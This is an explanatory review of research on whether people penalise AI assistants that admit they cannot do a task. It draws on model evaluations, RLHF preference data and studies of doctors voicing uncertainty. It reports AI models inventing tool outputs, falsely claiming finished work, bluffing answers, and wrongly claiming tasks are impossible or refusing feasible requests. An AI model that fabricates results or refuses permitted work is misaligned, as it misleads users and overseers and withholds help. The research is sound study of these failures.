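# Do users penalize AI assistants that admit they cannot do something?

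## What counts as admitting inability, and how ratings reach a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to reply to what people type. Developers then train these models further, partly on people's ratings of their replies. An assistant sometimes lacks the knowledge, tool or file that a request calls for. If people rate an assistant that admits this lower than one that makes something up, and developers train on those ratings, the model may learn to make things up. Several fields have studied whether people do rate this way, but they often use the same words in different senses, so an example will help define them.

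### Five replies to one request

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an assistant to open an attached payroll spreadsheet and say how much the firm paid out in March, but forgets to attach the file. The assistant could reply in at least five ways.

| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bluff | "The March payroll came to $48,210." |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not certain, but the March payroll was probably about $48,000." |
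| Abstention | "I don't know what the March payroll was." |
| Admission of inability, with a next step | "No spreadsheet came with your message, so I can't read the total. If you attach it or paste in the March rows, I'll add them up." |
| Policy refusal | "I don't go through documents that list people's salaries, because they contain private information." |

A bluff presents a guess, an invented result or unfinished work as something known or done. Hedging means giving an answer while expressing doubt about it. A hedge is honest when the doubt fits the facts. Researchers use "calibration" to mean how well a speaker's expressed confidence matches how often the speaker is right. The hedged reply in the table is poorly calibrated because its figure has no basis, though it gives the owner a reason to check.

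Abstention means giving no answer because the answer is unknown or too uncertain. An admission of inability is a statement that the assistant lacks the skill, tool, access or information to do what the user asked. The two often overlap, but in the payroll case only the admission identifies the missing file, which the owner can supply in seconds. After a bare abstention, the owner has to guess the cause. In a policy refusal, the model could carry out the request but declines on ethical or safety grounds.

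Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes two sets of 500 prompts that test how a model responds when it can't do what the user asks. One set asks the model to read a file, run code or query a database when it has no tool for doing so. The other refers to material that the user never supplied. For the tool prompts, the honest reply is to say that the tool is unavailable and, where useful, to suggest what the user could run instead. A reply counts as a hallucination if it invents the tool's output and leads the user to believe the tool ran.

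Bluffs of this kind were common until recently. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, from August 2025, describes a test in which researchers removed the images from questions about them. The older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model invented nothing in 93.8% of replies when context was missing and 84.8% when a tool was missing. Earlier Claude models often wrote fake records of a tool running. Anthropic built the tool prompts from cases in which one of those models had failed, so the tool results reflect hard cases rather than everyday use.

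### Why findings about one reply do not carry over to another

A model can improve on one kind of honesty and get worse on another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the new model invents missing inputs and falsely claims to have finished tasks less often than its predecessors. When answering factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Whether the new model appears to have improved or worsened therefore depends on which of these behaviors a researcher measures.

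Bluffing is also hard to detect from whether an answer is correct, because a guess may turn out right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Some of those answers may well have been correct, but they were still bluffs.

The answer format also affects whether a model admits inability. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, put the same unanswerable questions to thirteen models and changed only the format of the answer. One input was a viral post that showed 12,400 likes and no visible replies. In free text, GPT-5.5 admitted 98% of the time that it had no data on the replies. When a form had a required field for the replies' sentiment, the same model invented an answer 40 times out of 40. Ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time when the field was required. A model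 that invents an answer may therefore still be able to recognise what is missing, because sometimes the format leaves no obvious place to say so. However, adding an explicit "insufficient evidence" option made no difference to the nine open-weight models in the test.

Hedged replies are hard to classify. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) sorted replies to impossible coding requests into confident fabrication, refusal and hedged compliance, in which the model warns that something is wrong but writes the code anyway. Confident fabrication was the most common reply from every model. The models that fabricated least tended to hedge more, although the correlation was weak. Whether a hedged reply counts as honest depends on whether the researcher scores the warning or the code. A finding that users like or dislike hedges therefore doesn't show how they would react to a plain "I can't".

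Policy refusals differ from admissions of inability in where they place the blame. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into human refusals to argue that a speaker who pleads inability takes responsibility for the failure, one who cites a rule places it with an outside authority, and one who objects on moral grounds places it with the person who asked. A user who resents an ethical lecture is reacting to a judgment of the request. The owner of the missing spreadsheet has received no such judgment, so studies of refused requests for, say, weapons instructions don't show how that owner would react.

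Research does not always separate these cases. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer. The term also covers expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm. The survey names three grounds for abstaining: the question may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each ground has a matching pattern of internal activity in two small models, and that altering that pattern can increase or decrease abstention. It is still unclear what the patterns represent.

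The most useful distinction for work on inability comes from *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which sorts refusals in public training data into sixteen categories. The "should not" categories cover reasons such as privacy and legal compliance. The "cannot" categories cover missing skills, missing channels to the outside world, requests built on a false premise, and several kinds of missing information. The forgotten spreadsheet is a case of missing context. If the file had arrived but the assistant could not open it, the problem would have been a missing channel. The categories overlap, as von Recum and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a text-only model asked for a graphic image has both a policy reason and a technical reason to decline.

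### A penalty needs a comparison

An admission penalty is the drop in ratings, votes or continued use that an admission causes, compared with a stated alternative reply to the same request. A low rating means little without this comparison, since admissions might average two stars out of five simply because they occur on hard requests, where every reply does badly.

If the owner did attach the spreadsheet, one assistant might read it and give the right total while another says it cannot open spreadsheets. The owner would prefer the correct total, and that preference does not reward bluffing. Preferring an honest partial answer does not reward bluffing either. An assistant that can read only half of the rows, but adds those up and says which ones are missing, helps the owner more than one that only says "I can't".

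Only a comparison with a wrong answer can show that people reward bluffing. Here the owner chooses between an admission and an invented payroll figure of $48,210, and choosing the figure rewards bluffing. The owner may know the figure is wrong and prefer that reply anyway, but this seems unlikely for payroll. More plausibly, the owner wants the truth, believes the figure is correct, and might choose the admission after learning that it isn't. The recorded vote is the same in both cases.

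Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. Users may therefore rate a curt "I can't do that" lower partly because it is curt, and an experiment that uses only curt admissions cannot separate the effect of curtness from the effect of admitting inability.

### True and false admissions

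Some admissions deserve a low rating. An admission is true if the assistant could not have done the task, and false if it could.

*Skeptic* (2026), a study of AI systems that work out how to make robots perform tasks, gives a clear example of false claims of inability. A coordinating model closed several tasks by claiming that a necessary step was impossible. The researchers listed the claims that other runs had refuted, and for every task on the list, one of those runs reached a success rate of at least 90%. Some of the claims relied on a measurement of the wrong object. Others repeated the verdict on a related task, with no failed attempt to support them. Two more claims were not refuted, but only because no run had solved those tasks, which does not prove that the tasks were impossible.

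False admissions can also increase when developers encourage true ones, so a raw count of admissions is a poor measure of honesty. In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), researchers reminded image-editing models that they could refuse requests they were unable to complete. The four models whose refusals rose most also refused between 17.6% and 35.6% of the feasible requests. A fifth model refused feasible requests more often than infeasible ones. *RefusalBench* (2025) found a similar pattern in questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o, now outdated, almost never answered when it should have refused, but it wrongly refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

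A claim of inability may reflect a policy rather than a real limit. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined certain kinds of analysis in sensitive domains but readily performed them elsewhere. It had no access to privileged documents in either case, so missing information alone could not explain the difference. The evidence comes from one model's conversations, so it does not show how common the behaviour is.

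A study that pools true and false admissions will overstate how harshly people treat honesty, because some of its low ratings are fair responses to false admissions. Raters also have to tell the two apart in each reply they judge. The owner can check the message and see that no file is there, but may have no way to tell whether an assistant really cannot open spreadsheets when it says so.

### How a rating reaches the model

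Nobody has written a rule that scores how good a reply is, so developers collect people's judgments instead. Records of which reply a person chose, or how highly they rated each one, are called preference data. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the main ways to collect this data.

A paid worker compares two replies to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce that mark to a win or loss before training on it, so a slight preference for a bluff can count as much as a strong one. In some interfaces, raters score a single reply from one to five. Consumer products often show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or occasionally two replies side by side. Arena, a public website, lets visitors vote between replies from two models or declare a tie. A company may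 use such public feedback for training, or only to compare models.

Users also leave signals without pressing a rating button. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, a component that chooses which of several models handles a message. OpenAI trained it continuously on how often users preferred a response, on measured correctness, and on when users switched models. If users switch models after one admits it cannot do something, that could affect which model the router picks, but it would not by itself change how any of the models writes.

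The next step is the reward model, a separate model that learns from preference data to predict how much people will like a reply. It takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a score, and developers train it to score the replies people chose above the ones they rejected. The main model then goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. (The formula behind this step comes with the account of how low ratings could teach a model to bluff.)

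A reward model uses people's past choices to score replies to prompts that no one has rated. If raters repeatedly chose confident totals over admissions of inability, the model could give a high score to a confident total for the missing spreadsheet, even though it has no spreadsheet to check and no information about the firm. As Lambert points out, the chosen reply is only better than the alternatives shown, and the chosen and rejected replies may both be wrong. The same admission can beat a rambling non-answer and lose to a fluent invention, so whether training favors it depends on which replies the developer compares it with.

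Disagreement among raters tends to be lost before their ratings reach the main model. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair of replies, and found substantial disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Refusals, including those that cite a lack of capability, were one recurring cause. In one example, the prompt was "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", and one reply said the expression was impossible to evaluate while the other offered an interpretation. The expression comes to 20, so the admission was arguably false. Developers usually settle such splits by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one reply about as decisively when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. The main model could therefore be trained as if raters firmly preferred replies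 without admissions, even if only a narrow majority did.

Besides human ratings, rewards can come from AI judges or, for mathematics, from a program that checks the answer and marks the correct reply as the winner. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with its full human preference data and an account of how it collected them. Outsiders cannot directly count how often replies that admit inability lose in the data behind a commercial assistant.

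### Who the raters are, and what they can check

According to Lambert, professional workers produce most of the preference data for the popular assistants, usually through data companies and under long written instructions. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it uses crowd workers from outside platforms for "preference selection". The people who press thumbs buttons or vote on Arena are ordinary users, who get no instructions and don't have to check anything.

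Raters appear to care about correctness. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' judgments of whether a reply was correct agreed almost perfectly with their own judgments of its overall quality. But raters can only judge by what they believe is correct, and Zhang and colleagues add that errors can be hard to detect during rating. Raters who miss an invented figure credit it as if it were true, whereas an admission of inability gives them no answer to credit.

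Raters differ in what they can detect. The owner who typed the payroll request knows what was in the message and may know roughly what the firm pays its staff, but most users ask because they do not know the answer. A paid worker may have more time and a search engine but may lack the file, software or expertise needed for a proper check. Some researchers have asked whether someone other than the prompt's author should rate the reply, since authors may favour replies that flatter them. Lambert reports this as an open question. Using a separate rater has a drawback for judging admissions of inability, because the prompt's author is often the only person who knows for certain whether a file was attached.

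## How patients respond when doctors admit uncertainty or inability

Patients are in much the same position as the people who rate AI assistants. They usually ask because they don't know the answer, they often can't check what they hear, and many rate the doctor afterwards. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied how patients react when doctors express doubt. Most of this work concerns uncertainty about a diagnosis or a treatment. Fewer studies cover doctors who lack the means to help, and a separate body of research covers doctors who turn down a patient's request.

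### Experiments with staged consultations

In 1988, researchers at the University of Rochester reported an experiment with 304 people waiting for appointments at a university hospital clinic. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of five videotapes, in which a patient with a heart murmur asks about taking antibiotics as a precaution. Every version ends in a prescription. The doctor shows no doubt in two of them. In the other three, the doctor admits to being unsure, then either prescribes anyway, consults a book before prescribing, or consults a computer before prescribing.

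Viewers gave the highest ratings to the doctor who showed no doubt. They gave the lowest to the doctor who admitted doubt and did nothing about it, and to the one who opened the book. Ratings for the doctor who used the computer fell in between. Viewers who thought the doctor was more unsure tended to be less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.47 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between tapes, because viewers who disliked the doctor for some other reason may also have judged the doctor unsure.

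A later survey suggests that consulting a book does not in itself reduce patients' confidence in a doctor. In 2002, 66 general practitioners (GPs) in south-east England and 550 patients judged how fourteen expressions of uncertainty would affect that confidence. Eight were actions and six were statements (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021, *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, a review of sixteen papers). Both groups thought that saying "Let's see what happens" would be among the most damaging, and that asking a nurse for advice would also reduce confidence. They thought that looking something up in a book or on a computer would be harmless or even helpful. The Rochester doctor had first announced the doubt aloud, which may have done more harm than using the book. Patients also expected spoken doubt to do more harm than the GPs did. The survey collected predictions, though, and people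 can be wrong about how they would react.

The doctor's wording also matters. In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018) gave 71 parents one of three written scenes in which a doctor was uncertain about a child's diagnosis. In one, the doctor was explicit and said "not sure". In the other two, the doctor implied doubt, either by listing several possible diseases (a differential diagnosis) or by naming the "most likely" one. The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you're not sure* gives "it could be this disease or that disease" as an example of implicit wording. Parents who read the explicit version thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. A summary on a US government patient safety website adds that they were less satisfied with the care. The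 two implicit versions did about equally well.

All three doctors were uncertain, so this experiment compares ways of expressing doubt and does not measure how patients rate doubt against a confident diagnosis. The implicit versions also gave parents more information. A list of possible diseases is a partial answer, while a bare "not sure" is close to an abstention, so parents may have minded the missing information more than the doubt. Another possible explanation is that some parents did not notice the doubt. In *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review of nineteen studies, Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022) say it is unclear whether patients recognise uncertainty when a doctor only implies it. If they don't, implicit wording protects the doctor's rating by hiding the uncertainty the doctor meant to disclose.

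The penalty may depend on the doctor's gender. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Physician Communication Style as a Function of Patient Characteristics* (Cousin, 2012), 120 adults imagined having back pain and read what a doctor told them about it. The confident doctor said that cold or warm compresses are ineffective. The uncertain one said, "I cannot tell you whether cold or warm compresses are effective." Some participants read that the doctor was a woman and others that the doctor was a man. On a five-point scale, uncertainty lowered average satisfaction with the woman from 3.51 to 2.32, a large drop of 1.29 standard deviations. Satisfaction with the man fell from 2.72 to 2.49, which could easily be chance.

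Cousin suggests that people expect less of women in medicine and take an admission of doubt as confirmation. The averages don't fit this explanation well. Participants rated the uncertain woman and the uncertain man about the same, but they rated the confident woman well above the confident man, so her rating dropped more with uncertainty. People with low expectations of women would be unlikely to rate the confident woman so highly unless her confidence had pleasantly surprised them. The evidence that the penalty for uncertainty differed between the woman and the man was also borderline (p = 0.049).

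Other experiments do not show the same pattern. In *Is it good to express uncertainty to a patient?*, Blanch, Hall and colleagues (2009) showed recordings of medical students to 244 people, who rated them from the patient's point of view. The more often students voiced doubt, the lower their ratings, and the link was stronger for male students than for female students. In *Effects of communication about uncertainty and oncologist gender on the physician-patient relationship*, Blanch-Hartigan, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) found that neither the cancer specialist's gender nor the specialist's words made a difference to former cancer patients in the Netherlands. Their trust fell, and their interest in a second opinion rose, when the specialist conveyed uncertainty non-verbally. Because the three experiments found different effects of gender, a doctor's gender does not reliably predict how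 much patients will penalize an admission.

In most of these experiments each person saw only one doctor. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 members of the British public two versions of the same consultation and asked which they preferred. The patient had either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor made the remaining uncertainty plain in one version and did not mention it in the other. Seventy-one people (64%, with a margin of error from 55% to 73%) preferred the doctor who disclosed more uncertainty, although that version was more worrying by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

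Viewers also rated each video separately. Satisfaction, trust and perceived competence were all slightly higher for the more uncertain doctor, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Cox and colleagues found a clear preference only when they asked viewers to choose between the two doctors.

Viewers' reasons help explain why this result differs from the earlier ones. Most often, they said they wanted to be better informed. The doctor who disclosed more uncertainty also said more about which illnesses the tests had ruled out and which they might have missed. Some viewers thought words such as "likely" and "unlikely" made the doctor sound more honest. A minority found the extra detail confusing or frightening, and a few thought the doctor lacked confidence. The viewers were older and better educated than the British public, and about three-quarters had a degree, although preferences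 did not differ detectably by education. The doctor in these videos also explained a good deal, so the result does not show that people would welcome a doctor who said only "I don't know".

### Observations of real consultations

Patients responded less negatively to uncertainty in recordings of real visits than in most of the experiments. Gordon, Joos and Byrne (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, taped visits by 216 patients to 43 doctors at a clinic the patients attended regularly. Doctors made direct statements of uncertainty, such as "It's not clear", in 71% of visits. Patients whose doctors made more of these statements were more satisfied.

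But the same doctors also gave patients more information, made more positive remarks and did more to treat them as partners. When Gordon and colleagues accounted for this, the link between uncertainty and satisfaction disappeared. Dahm and colleagues interpret the result to mean that expressing uncertainty raises satisfaction only when the doctor also does these other things. It could equally mean that expressing uncertainty has no effect and the other behaviour pleases patients by itself. The doctors also expressed more uncertainty to patients who had more education, asked more questions and wanted more information, and such patients may take it better. All of the patients were men at a clinic for US veterans, and most probably had a long-term illness, so they may have been used to hearing that medicine has limits.

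Cousin followed the back pain experiment with a study of filmed visits between 36 GPs in French-speaking Switzerland and 69 of their patients. An observer rated how much uncertainty each doctor expressed. More uncertainty was associated with lower satisfaction only when the doctor was a woman and the patient was a man. The relationship was steep, with a standardised coefficient of −0.95, but it rests on at most sixteen men, because only sixteen of the doctors were women and none of them saw more than one male patient in the study. Satisfaction averaged 4.62 out of 5 across all visits, which left little room to detect differences among the other patients. The published version, *When physician-expressed uncertainty leads to patient dissatisfaction* (2013), concludes that the issue for female doctors is how to communicate uncertainty, since patients have a right to know about it.

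A larger American study found no penalty, but its design could easily have missed one. Actors posing as patients visited 100 doctors and said they were worried about "something serious". In the waiting rooms, 4,746 real patients filled in questionnaires about the same doctors. Cox and colleagues report in their review that doctors who said "I don't know" to the actors did not get lower ratings from the real patients. But those patients had not heard the conversations with the actors, and "I don't know" was the least common response the researchers observed. The study shows that doctors who sometimes admit ignorance are not generally unpopular, but it did not measure how patients react when they hear the admission.

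Both reviews describe the evidence as mixed, partly because researchers count different things as uncertainty. None of the sixteen papers in the review by Cox and colleagues clearly defined uncertainty about a diagnosis. Some researchers counted admissions that the doctor lacked knowledge, and others counted explanations of what a test could and could not rule out. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) gave 36 hospital doctors the same written cases and found marked differences in how much uncertainty they communicated.

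Doctors who don't mention their doubts may get a good rating on the day and cause harm later. In one set of interviews that Cox and colleagues review, patients had learned they had cancer only after going to an emergency department. Their GPs had often attributed their symptoms to something harmless without mentioning any alternative, which may have made them slower to return. In an Australian study of diagnostic errors, one patient with appendicitis had not understood that the first diagnosis, gastroenteritis, was provisional. Patients who fill in a satisfaction form as they leave the surgery cannot yet know about such harm.

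### Why the results differ

Patients' responses depend partly on whether doctors say what they will do about their uncertainty. In the Rochester tapes, viewers gave some of the lowest ratings to the doctor who admitted uncertainty and then ignored it. Cousin notes that in the English survey, "I don't know" harmed confidence more than "I need time to find out". A doctor who uses the second phrase also admits not knowing, but commits to finding the answer. Support may help even when it includes no new medical information. *Possible alleviation of symptoms and side effects through clinicians’ nocebo information* reports an experiment with videos about treatment side effects, in which viewers were more satisfied and more trusting when the clinician promised continuing support. The experiment did not test admissions of uncertainty, so it is only indirect evidence.

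Familiarity may also soften the reaction. In the English survey, the patients who expected the most damage from a doctor's doubt were younger, were of lower social class and had known their GP for less time. The American veterans, who were happier with doctors who voiced more doubt, were regular patients. But patients who cannot tolerate doubt may already have left, which might also explain this pattern. Cousin excluded people who had seen the doctor more than four times, on the grounds that dissatisfied patients tend to find another doctor.

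People who only imagine being ill may judge more harshly than real patients. In Cousin's back pain experiment, both women and men appeared to rate the uncertain female doctor lower, while in the real consultations only men did. Readers of a short written scene have little to judge except the doctor's words, whereas real patients have also met the doctor, been examined and perhaps received some relief. But imagining being ill doesn't always lead to a penalty, since the viewers who preferred more uncertainty in the 2025 British study were imagining it too.

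The alternative people compare the doubt with probably matters more. The Rochester viewers who saw a hesitant doctor lost some reassurance and got nothing they could use in return, while the British viewers learned what might still be wrong and when to worry. The two results are compatible if patients dislike doubt but will accept it in exchange for information. That explanation also fits the parents' preference for a list of diseases over a plain "not sure", although that experiment could not separate the effect of the information from that of the softer wording.

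The lower ratings in Rochester show a dislike of hearing a doctor express doubt, but none of these experiments tested whether patients would choose a confident doctor if they knew the confidence was misplaced. The viewers never learned which doctor had the correct diagnosis, and the researchers did not make the confident doctor's advice false.

### Doctors who cannot help and doctors who say no

Being unsure of a diagnosis differs from lacking the means to reach one. *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that a doctor on a video call cannot look inside a child's ear. A doctor who tells the parents this is admitting an inability, much like an AI assistant that says it has no spreadsheet to read. The parents can respond by taking the child to a clinic.

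There is little direct evidence on how patients rate doctors who admit they cannot do something. The English survey comes closest, because some of its items describe a doctor turning to someone or something else for help. Patients thought they would lose confidence in a doctor who asked a nurse, but not in one who consulted a computer. They may have felt that a doctor should know anything a nurse knows but can't be expected to remember every drug and dose. If so, how much confidence people lose in a speaker who admits inability depends on whether they think the speaker should have been able to do the task.

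Researchers have also rarely distinguished "I don't know" from "nobody knows". Cousin observes that a doctor's uncertainty can come from gaps in their own knowledge or from the limits of medical science, but then treats the two together. Patients might well blame a doctor only for the first. The sentence about compresses, "I cannot tell you", could mean either, so the people who disliked it may have been reacting to different things.

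A doctor who denies a patient's request could order the scan or write the prescription but judges it unnecessary, so a denial is more like an assistant's policy refusal than an admission of inability. Anthony Jerant and colleagues studied real requests of this kind and found that denials were associated with lower physician ratings, according to Medical Xpress' *Denying patient requests lowers physician ratings* (2017). Because the study measured only an association, the patients who were denied may have been harder to please in the first place.

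Jerant suggests watchful waiting, in which doctor and patient hold off on treatment and see how the symptoms develop, as a middle way between refusing outright and agreeing immediately. This seems to conflict with the English survey, where "Let's see what happens" was one of the worst things a doctor could say. Doctors can resolve the conflict by safety-netting, which gives the patient a plan by explaining which symptoms to look out for and when to come back.

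Doctors have reasons to avoid saying no even when they think it is right. Joseph Ross, a medical journal editor quoted in The Rheumatologist, says doctors are wary of denying requests because denials lower satisfaction and because explaining why a patient does not need something takes longer than agreeing to it. *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, a survey of 1,050 US physicians, adds that satisfaction scores can affect a doctor's income. It also cites evidence that patients in managed care, where an insurer controls spending, believe doctors turn down requests to save money. Low ratings after a denial may therefore partly reflect suspicion about the doctor's motives, which patients have less reason to feel when the doctor plainly lacks a needed instrument.

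### Satisfaction scores and unnecessary prescriptions

If patients reward doctors for giving them what they want, doctors may start to give it even when it does no good. Antibiotics for coughs and colds are a useful test because most of these infections are viral, and antibiotics do not work on viruses. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues examined 8,437 patient-rated online consultations for respiratory infections. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 66% of visits ended with an antibiotic, 15% with some other drug and 18% with no prescription. Martinez considers the antibiotic figure far too high.

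Becker's Hospital Review's *Are physicians overprescribing antibiotics to get higher ratings from patients?* reports that 72% of patients gave five stars after a visit with no prescription, and 86% did after a prescription for something other than an antibiotic. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study suggests antibiotic stewardship, high provider ratings can coexist* reports that the odds of five stars were more than three times as high after an antibiotic. Tripling the odds would raise a 72% chance of five stars to roughly 89%. In 2019, CIDRAP reported that Cleveland Clinic researchers had found a similar association in parents' ratings of online consultations for their children.

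Most patients who received other drugs instead of an antibiotic still gave top marks. Some may have wanted any treatment, or a sign that the doctor had taken them seriously. Others may have had different symptoms, for which the other drug was the right choice. The researchers did not assign prescriptions at random, so the ratings do not show which of these explanations are correct.

A later study suggests that doctors can prescribe fewer antibiotics and keep their ratings. Kambam and Salehian (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied a practice with an active programme to limit antibiotics. The study covered 68,607 visits to 298 doctors and other clinicians, according to the healthcare company Included Health. Compared with visits without a prescription, the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high when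 patients received an antibiotic and 1.55 times as high when they received another kind of prescription. But more than 95% of visits got five stars. For a clinician with a 95% chance of five stars, odds 2.56 times as high would correspond to a chance of about 98%, which is a weak incentive to prescribe an antibiotic that won't help.

Longer visits also got better ratings, with each extra minute raising the odds of five stars by about 3%. By a rough calculation, a clinician would need fifteen more minutes to raise the odds as much as a non-antibiotic prescription does. This supports Ross's point about time, since explaining a refusal well takes a doctor longer than writing a prescription.

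These studies show that patients give higher ratings when they receive antibiotics, but not that doctors prescribe antibiotics to get those ratings. Martinez argues that the scores create an incentive to do so, which is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how the same doctors prescribe with and without scores at stake. Satisfaction scores also carry useful information. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a review in which 77% of 55 studies linked a better patient experience to safer or more effective care, but cautions that this evidence is observational too. A hospital that ignored patients' ratings altogether would probably miss some real failures.

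### What carries over to AI assistants

A patient usually sees one doctor and, with no second answer to compare, judges that doctor against expectations or memories of other doctors. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. When paid raters compare two replies, they may see an admission of inability next to a confident answer to the same question. The admission could look worse because the other reply appears to do what was asked, or better if the disagreement prompts the rater to check the confident answer.

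The closest clinical parallel is the British study in which people chose between two videos and preferred the more uncertain doctor. But both doctors gave a reasonable assessment of the case, and the uncertain one gave more information. When a rater compares "I can't read the spreadsheet" with an invented payroll total, the honest reply contains less of what the user asked for. The British result is therefore better evidence about careful hedging than about admissions of inability.

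The benefit of offering a next step seems more likely to carry over to AI assistants. Patients sometimes reacted better when doctors did something about their uncertainty, and an assistant can do the same by asking for the missing file or suggesting where to look. The medical evidence does not settle how much this would help. In the Rochester tapes, which varied what the doctor did after admitting doubt, viewers rated the doctor who checked a computer above the one who did nothing, but they gave the doctor who opened a book some of the lowest ratings.

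Other findings depend on things a text assistant lacks. It has no face or tone of voice, which mattered more than words to the former cancer patients in the Netherlands, and users have not usually known it for years. The stakes also differ, since a doctor's doubt may leave a patient frightened about cancer, while a missing attachment is a small practical problem. The user can often confirm at a glance that an attachment is missing, but a patient can rarely confirm that a diagnosis is truly uncertain. For these reasons, users might penalize an assistant's admission less than patients penalize a doctor's, at least when the user can see that it is true.

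Ratings also affect doctors and AI assistants differently. A doctor who worries about scores still has professional guidelines and a conscience to weigh against them. In Britain, for example, the General Medical Council tells doctors to explain to patients when they are uncertain about a diagnosis. In RLHF, if the ratings used to train the reward model favour confident made-up answers, the developers have to correct for this themselves, through other rewards or instructions to the raters.

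## How people rate an AI that says it cannot answer

None of the experiments with doctors compared an admission of doubt with confident advice that was wrong. This comparison is easier with AI because researchers can prepare a correct answer, a false answer and an admission for the same question and show them to different people. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 599 US adults in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*.

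### Correct answers, false answers and admissions

Each participant saw 18 questions, such as whether you should wash chicken before cooking it or what happens if you swallow gum. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written all the replies in advance, and an animation typed them out as if a model were answering live. The correct answers followed the ones in TruthfulQA. The false answers changed an important fact but were still believable. Correct and false answers were each two short sentences long. The admission stated only that the model was "unable to answer that question".

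The first of five groups saw nine correct and nine false answers. Two groups saw two admissions that the system couldn't answer among their 18 replies, and two saw four, with the remaining replies split evenly between correct and false. In each pair, one group saw admissions without a reason and the other saw admissions with one, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The researchers rotated the replies so that each question appeared as an admission equally often, which means harder questions can't explain why people rated admissions lower.

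After each reply, participants rated how satisfied they were with the AI's answer, from 1 to 5. The averages were as follows.

| Group | Correct answer | False answer | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No admissions | 3.78 | 2.97 | none shown |
| Two admissions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two admissions, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four admissions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
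| Four admissions, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants were almost 1.8 points less satisfied with a bare admission than with a false answer. This gap was more than twice the one between false and correct answers. They preferred false answers to admissions even though they could tell false answers from correct ones to some extent, rating the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and false ones at about 3.1.

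Among people who saw the system admit twice that it could not answer, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. Among those who saw four admissions, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Reasons did not reliably make the system seem more confident, so perceived confidence does not explain why they helped. The reasons may have become less effective with repetition, since people who saw four admissions read each reason twice instead of once.

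Admissions slightly lowered satisfaction even when they were rare and came with a reason. Ratings averaged 3.21 over all 18 replies, compared with 3.38 in the group that saw no admissions, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment may overstate this drop because its two admissions replaced one correct answer and one false one, whereas a well-calibrated assistant would mostly admit inability where it would otherwise have been wrong. But if both admissions had replaced false answers, the group averages imply a score of about 3.26, which is still below 3.38, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the assistant that gave false answers instead of admitting inability.

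### Whether the admissions deserved their low ratings

Some of the penalty may have been fair. GPT-5 and Gemini had the correct answers to all of these questions, so the admissions were false, meaning the assistant could have done what it said it couldn't. Participants probably suspected this, since nearly three-quarters of them used AI tools at least a few times a week. They had good reason to be annoyed by a modern assistant that could not say whether tap water is safe to drink. The experiment therefore shows how people react to unnecessary admissions, and they may be more forgiving when the assistant really can't answer.

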